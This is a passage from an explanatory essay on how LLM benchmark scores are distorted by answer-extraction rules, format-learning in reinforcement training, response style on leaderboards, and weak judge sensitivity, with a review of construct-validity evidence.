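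Multiple-choice versions of the same problems scored only 0.26. In most of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer on its own, so this score doesn't measure formatting errors.

Answer matching has limits. To make sure each question had one specific answer, Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they took from two multiple-choice benchmarks. They also didn't test whether a model could get a wrong answer accepted by giving several answers at once, which is how lenient grading rules usually fail.

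### A re-marked leaderboard

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's math checker with a more lenient one, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. On the 1,324-problem test, models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points.

The average understates the effect on the ranking, because the gains were very uneven. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because those models usually boxed their answers and the old program couldn't read boxed answers. The top 20 on the math test changed completely. The top four places on the overall leaderboard, which also included other tests, stayed the same, but many models lower down rose by 200 places or more.

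Some of the 4.66 points came from models that ignored the required closing sentence, and some from models that included it but wrote an answer the old checker couldn't convert or compare. Hugging Face doesn't separate these causes, so the figure measures the checker's failures as a whole. The biggest gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets or matrices.

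Many models now rarely give unreadable answers. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms with fixed answer labels, 17 of 21 models gave none, so unreadable answers can't explain the score gaps between those 17. But in *AMEL* (2026), which asked for yes/no judgments, 22.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses were unreadable, compared with 0.05% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Many of the unreadable responses were conditional answers that began with phrases like "This depends on". A better parser can't turn those into a yes or a no, and on some questions "it depends" may be the best answer.

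### Training gains that came from the answer format

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards the responses the program marks correct. The program can only reward an answer it can extract, so the training also teaches the model where to put its answers. If the test uses the same format, the score can rise even if the answers don't improve.

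To measure this, Lyu scored the same stored responses with several extractors. For the Qwen2.5-7B pair from the opening example, the estimated gain from training on 500 ARC-Challenge questions depended heavily on which one did the reading:

| What the extractor reads | Gain from training |
| --- | --- |
| Only boxed answers | +30.6 points |
| Boxes and other explicit answers (Lyu's extractor) | +9.8 points |
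| Boxes, then letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 point |
| A line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The true gain is probably close to zero. On a sample of 80 of these questions, the LLM readers found that both models were right 90% of the time.

Lyu then pooled results from four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code but 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor, so format accounted for 82% of the larger gain. This share was 77% with the LLM readers, and 79% even when the prompt included an instruction to box the answer.

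These shares may not apply to published results, because Lyu wrote the prompts and chose box-reading extractors for these benchmarks. For the extractor that also reads letters in the text, the share was 56%. It was only 2.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method. Even before training, that model boxed its answers 99% of the time when asked, so training could barely raise that rate. With only one such pair, we can't tell whether size or the training method made the difference.

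Format can also hide the effect of training on accuracy. In a 100-question pilot with a Llama model, training moved answers away from the places that Lyu's extractor reads. Readable answers fell from 80 to 53 and the score fell by 19 points, although accuracy among readable answers rose from 73.8% to 75.5%.

#### The same effect in a controlled training run

Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school math problems, telling it to write its final answer after four hash signs and rewarding it only when the answer there was correct. Under strict scoring, which counts only what follows the hash signs, accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. Under lenient scoring, which falls back on the last number in the response, accuracy rose 4.6 points, from about 71%. Most of the gain under strict scoring therefore came from putting answers after the hash signs.

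Two people also judged a sample of the responses by hand. They estimated the gain in correct answers at 2 to 5 points, depending on how ambiguous cases are counted. The uncertainty range is wide (−27 to +30 points), but even a 30-point gain would be less than half the strict gain.

Sensitivity to prompt wording is a separate problem from sensitivity to the extractor, because a new prompt changes the responses themselves. But the two problems can overlap. When Chang and colleagues reworded the prompt, the untrained model's strict score rose from 11.1% to 54.4%. Its lenient score stayed at about 71%, so the new wording mainly changed where the model put its answers.

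#### Format rewards and weak baselines

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding any response that put an answer in a box, whether or not the answer was correct. The model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems, initially 49.4%, rose by 13.8 points. It rose by 29.1 points when only correct answers were rewarded.

Another result from the paper makes it unlikely that nearly half of the ordinary gain is formatting. When responses also had to avoid Python code to earn the reward, the format reward stopped working, but a model that only needed to learn to use the box should still have improved. Before training, this model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses (without running it), and those responses were right more often than the rest. The format reward made it use code more often, which changes how the model solves a problem as well as how it presents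 the answer.

Random rewards also raised accuracy, by 21.4 points. In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this gain to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens habits the model already has. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists two rival explanations, one of which is that the model had already seen the test problems, and describes the question as unresolved.

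The starting score of 49.4% is also in dispute. In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported a much lower score for the untrained model than official or standardized evaluations did. In other evaluations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 64% on these problems before training, about the same as the 63.2% it scored after training with the format reward.

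A better evaluation might also raise the score after training, so this doesn't prove that the reward achieved nothing. The essay's comparison also combines the effect of format with other causes, such as sampling settings and limits on response length. Only rescoring both sets of responses in the same way, as Lyu did, can isolate the part of the score difference due to answer extraction.

A model that revises its own answers can also appear to improve when it has only fixed the format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore separates revisions that change the content of an answer from those that make it readable or unreadable.

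### When the format is part of the test

If a hotel's booking software can only read dates in a fixed format, a correct date in any other format is useless. A benchmark for that job should use a strict extractor and count format errors as failures. On a mathematics test, format errors are weak evidence about a model's mathematical ability.

Even a strict test should penalize a model's formatting only when the model ignores a format the prompt asked for. One extractor in Lyu's comparison looks for a line starting with "Answer:", which Lyu's prompts never requested. That extractor scored the trained model at exactly 0% in 14 of 25 comparisons.

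A high score in one format also doesn't show that a model can follow format instructions in general. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, then asked it to put them after four hash signs instead. The model did this 95% of the time before training, but the rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose slightly in the fifth. When the model failed to use the hash signs, it almost always boxed the answer. This loss wouldn't show up in a test that asks for boxed answers or one that accepts either format.

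Benchmark operators can show such changes by publishing the share of responses that follow the requested format alongside a strict and a lenient accuracy score. The two scores can differ even when every response follows the format. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, 67 of 500 responses had the correct answer in a box but a wrong one after the hash signs, where the answer was requested. In one of those responses, the model worked out that the answer was −50 and then wrote 50 after the hash signs. An extractor that reads the box would count that response as correct, but software that reads the requested field would receive the wrong number.

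## What a style share shows about a benchmark's validity

A small style share looks like good news for a benchmark. If style explains only 5% of the variance in scores, the other 95% seems to come from whatever the benchmark is supposed to measure. A style-adjusted score invites the same reasoning, since the adjustment appears to leave only ability behind. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Style is irrelevant to the ability the benchmark is named after.
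2. The analysis captures all of style.
3. Whatever isn't style is ability.
4. So a benchmark with a small style share, or with scores adjusted for style, measures that ability.

The conclusion follows from the three statements above it, but none of them is safe to assume.

### Whether style belongs in the score

There is a good case for treating style as a nuisance on a test of knowledge. Bold type doesn't make an explanation of why bread goes stale any more accurate, and a developer can add it without improving the model's knowledge. The opposing view is that a clear layout and a suitable tone are part of what people want from an answer, because a correct explanation isn't much use to a reader who gives up halfway through.

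Both views can be right about different uses of a score. Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to an interpretation of test scores, not to the test. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the American mathematics teachers' council counted it as part of a broader ability called "mathematical power". The same differences in scores can therefore be contamination or part of the ability, depending on how the scores are interpreted.

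Suppose model A leads model B by 20 points on a leaderboard, and 15 of those points come from A's clearer layout. A company that wants a model to write help pages should count all 20 points, but one that wants a model to fill in a database that nobody reads should count only the other 5.

A benchmark's operator can defend the first premise by stating a narrow purpose in advance, such as measuring whether models get medical facts right. Layout is then irrelevant by definition. The operator of a leaderboard that ranks models for everyday chat can't use this defense, and users may also disagree about how much style should count in chat.

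*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, then compared these rankings with the overall ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. The paper concludes that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

These users cast too few votes to support that conclusion. The data include 20 models, so a user who casts 25 votes sees each model about 2.5 times. If all users had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, chance would add noise with a standard deviation of 32 points, and one user's observed win rates would correlate with the true ones at only 0.43. With 59 votes, roughly the sample average, the correlation would be 0.59. The Elo result is therefore not far below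 what users with identical tastes would produce.

Sparse data alone don't easily explain the 0.04. But both correlations come from the same votes, so the difference between them must come from the rating method. Bradley–Terry fits are unreliable with so few votes. For example, a model that won every vote it appeared in has no finite strength estimate.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' personal Elo ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts, with 35% less error than when they assumed that everyone had average preferences. This is some evidence of real differences in taste, but they chose the predictor's design and tested it on the same 18 users. The study also didn't measure which response style each user preferred. An analyst could test for such preferences by fitting separate style coefficients for groups of users, each with far more votes than one person casts.

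### Style that the analysis misses

Suppose that a model's score is the sum of three independent parts: ability, with a variance of 1; length and markdown, with a variance of 0.1; and flattery and humor, with a variance of 0.4. An analyst who measures only length and markdown will report a style share of 6.7% (0.1/1.5), but the full share is 33% (0.5/1.5). Flattery will still raise scores that have been adjusted for length and markdown.

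Developers can widen this gap by tuning their models toward whatever the leaderboard doesn't control for. This is why style control only partly protected against submissions like Meta's customized Llama 4 model.

If all developers come to use the same amount of markdown, the measured style share can fall even though voters care about style as much as before. A new model that writes plain text would still lose points for its lack of markdown.

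Measuring more features captures more style but also more content. For example, a style-only predictor can use an apology to detect a refusal, which is content. Adjusting for even one feature can remove some ability from the scores, as AlpacaEval's length adjustment appears to do. Because the errors go in both directions, a reported style share isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on the true share.

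An operator could partly check a benchmark's style adjustment by rewriting a model's answers in a warmer tone, collecting new votes and seeing whether the style-adjusted score rises. A rise would show that the adjustment misses some of the effect of tone. If the score didn't change, the operator would have ruled out a remaining effect from warmth, but not from other kinds of style.

### What else is in the remainder

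Even if style were measured perfectly, the remaining variance would reflect other things besides ability. Random noise is the easiest of these to deal with, because repeated scoring shows how large it is.

Memorized test items are harder to detect. Suppose two models would each get 60% of new questions right, but one saw 20 of a test's 100 questions in training and remembers the answers. That model's expected score is 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. Its 8-point lead doesn't come from style, so it would count as ability in a style analysis. *Measuring what Matters* reports that models do significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark, and gives contamination of the training data as the likely reason.

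A judge's consistent mistakes also end up in the remainder. If a judge marks a common medical myth as correct, models that repeat the myth gain points regardless of how they write. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that LLM judges often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a score labeled "relevance" may partly measure how smoothly an answer reads.

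A benchmark can also leave out part of the ability it is named after, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a math competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on them and still fail on problems with large numbers. Breaking down the score variance can't reveal this gap, because abilities that a test never uses don't contribute to differences in its scores.

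#### Model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis released in February 2026, argues that common statistical methods for analyzing benchmark scores wrongly treat a model's size as a capability. It analyzes 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The scoring program took the multiple-choice letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, so response style could hardly affect the scores. Even so, it still isn't clear what the scores measure.

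The thesis first uses factor analysis, which tries to explain many scores with a few hidden quantities called factors. With two factors, the formula for each task would be

score = loading 1 × factor 1 + loading 2 × factor 2 + error

where a loading is how strongly the task depends on a factor. The thesis fitted five factors. One of them accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common, and it had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. A researcher might be tempted to call this factor general reasoning ability. But the number of parameters alone explained 47% of its variance, although the analysis had received no information about size.

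The thesis proposes a structured capabilities model, in which each capability depends on the logarithm of the parameter count and scores rise with capabilities along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Under this model, the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

The S-shaped curve, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A version with the curve but no information about size split the variance (41%, 37% and 14%) almost exactly as the version with size did. The thesis's own results therefore don't support its explanation that including size shows the dominant factor was an illusion.

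The structured model also had a lower average error than a rival method when predicting scores on tasks left out of the fit (1.16 compared with 1.47). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

A factor that rises with model size isn't necessarily an error. Larger models may score higher because they reason better, just as older children score higher on vocabulary tests because they know more words. The high correlations between tasks still make it hard to interpret one task's score as a specific skill, since much of that score may reflect whatever makes large models better at nearly everything.

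### Judges that ignore both style and content

A benchmark's scores can be unaffected by style and still contain no information about ability. A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 has no style effect, but its scores can't rank models. Ranking models alphabetically would produce a perfectly stable order that is also unaffected by style, but it wouldn't measure ability either.

Chen and colleagues make this point precise with two rates. Invariance is how often a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that changes only style. Sensitivity is how often the verdict changes after an edit to the content that should change it. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two rates would give each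 of them 0.5, so researchers need to report the rates separately. Neither rate limits the other, so evidence about style alone can't establish sensitivity.

They measured both rates for seven judges, mostly small or inexpensive models, that had to assess whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. A language model made one small edit to each sentence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example by changing "some" to "all", and others made it more confident, for example by removing "may". The style edits changed the formatting, register or clause order. A model from a different family checked the edits, and none of the judges came from either family.

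Three people independently labeled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers used people because the experiment might only have measured agreement between models if a language model had also decided which edits should change the verdict. Two labelers agreed on 85% of the pairs on average. The researchers kept an edit only if a majority thought it had the intended effect, which left 246 of the 288 content edits.

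Only 96 of the 190 style edits remained, mainly because the researchers dropped two types that lengthened sentences. The labelers couldn't agree on whether the longer sentences claimed more. Some early padding added a claim through phrases like "as is well known". Even after a filter removed such phrases, one labeler often thought a more precise description changed the claim. The invariance results therefore don't cover length, which had the largest style coefficient on Arena.

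Each judge graded the sentences on a scale. The researchers then turned each judge's grades into verdicts, using a cutoff that kept that judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
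| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits but changed after only 31.9% of the content edits. The two judges least affected by style edits were also the least affected by content edits, so choosing a judge for its resistance to style would have meant choosing one of the two worst at detecting overclaiming.

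The researchers chose the cutoffs to guarantee high invariance, so the informative result is how little sensitivity remained at that level. Looser cutoffs would have raised sensitivity and lowered invariance.

The content edits were also subtle. Judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", and after 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. Larger changes are easier to notice, and in Soumik's experiment judges preferred a complete answer to a heavily cut version at least 88% of the time. The average of 0.319 therefore shouldn't be applied to factual errors, or to the strongest current judges. But Llama 4 Scout's results are enough to show that a small style effect doesn't establish validity. The model hardly ever changed its verdict when a sentence was reformatted or reworded, but it also kept its verdict after nine out of ten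 edits that should have changed it.

### The evidence a validity claim needs

Messick describes validation as building a case for an interpretation of the scores, which includes weakening rival explanations. A small style share makes it less plausible that the scores mainly reflect response style. Benchmark developers also need positive evidence that the scores reflect the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

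#### Planted errors

An operator can test a benchmark's sensitivity to errors by adding known errors to good answers and having its usual judge or voters score them. For a benchmark of medical advice, the errors might include a wrong dose, a missing warning and an unjustified "definitely". Doctors, rather than a language model, should decide how serious each error is. Every error should lower the score, and serious errors should lower it the most.

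The operator should measure the effects of style and of errors on the same answers so that they can be compared. If a wrong dose lowers a score by 0.3 points and adding headers raises it by 0.4, a dangerous answer with headers will score higher than an otherwise identical safe answer without them.

#### Agreement with other measures

A benchmark's scores should also agree with independent measures of the same ability, and agree less closely with measures of other abilities. Psychologists call the first property convergent validity and the second discriminant validity. For example, two mathematics benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a mathematics benchmark and a geography quiz do.

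The measures a benchmark is compared with need to use different methods as well as different questions. Suppose a mathematics benchmark scored by an LLM judge has a correlation of 0.55 with a mathematics test that has an answer key, and 0.85 with a creative writing benchmark scored by the same judge. The judge's general preferences, which could well include style, then probably influence the mathematics scores more than mathematical ability does. Without the creative writing comparison, the 0.55 correlation would look like reasonable support for the benchmark's validity.

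Researchers usually validate LLM judges against human ratings, but Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the ratings themselves may not be valid. They examine SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Later studies had LLM judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed or left out the definition of fluency. When people and LLM judges rate summaries in such different ways, even a high correlation between their scores doesn't show what they agree about.

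In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. Benchmarks of different concepts often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or score format agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept.

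The BBQ benchmark tests whether models rely on social stereotypes when they answer questions. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so the low bias they report may partly reflect good reasoning.

Some of the overlap between abilities probably comes from the wide range of models, as with the judges' criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, since the open models in the study have between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters. The BBQ result is also harder to interpret because safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. BBQ could measure one kind of bias well and still look out of place among other bias benchmarks if each defines bias differently.

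#### Performance in use

For someone choosing a model, the most useful evidence shows whether a higher score predicts better results in the job they need it for. A tutoring benchmark, for example, should predict how much pupils learn from each model.

This kind of evidence can also help decide whether style belongs in the score. Suppose the raw scores correlate at 0.6 with pupils' later exam results and the style-adjusted scores at only 0.5. The adjustment has probably removed something that helped pupils, such as clear explanations. If the adjusted scores predict the results better, style was more likely distorting the raw scores. Messick similarly argues that difficult wording distorts a test of subject knowledge but may be relevant if the test is used only to predict success in a job that requires reading.

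Such a test would need many models, because with only 20, a difference of 0.1 between two correlations could easily be due to chance. It would also need an outcome other than users' votes or satisfaction ratings, which may reward the same style as the benchmark.

#### How often benchmarks provide it

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

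| Evidence in the paper | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Any evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only argue that their tasks resemble real work. Even a comparison with a more realistic setting may not support the benchmark, since the results may disagree. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

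The review also covers mostly benchmarks on which style has less influence. About 81% of the papers scored at least some answers by exact matching, while 17% used LLM judges and 13% used human ratings. The review could miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The percentages therefore only roughly indicate how often today's leaderboard operators back up their claims about what the scores measure.
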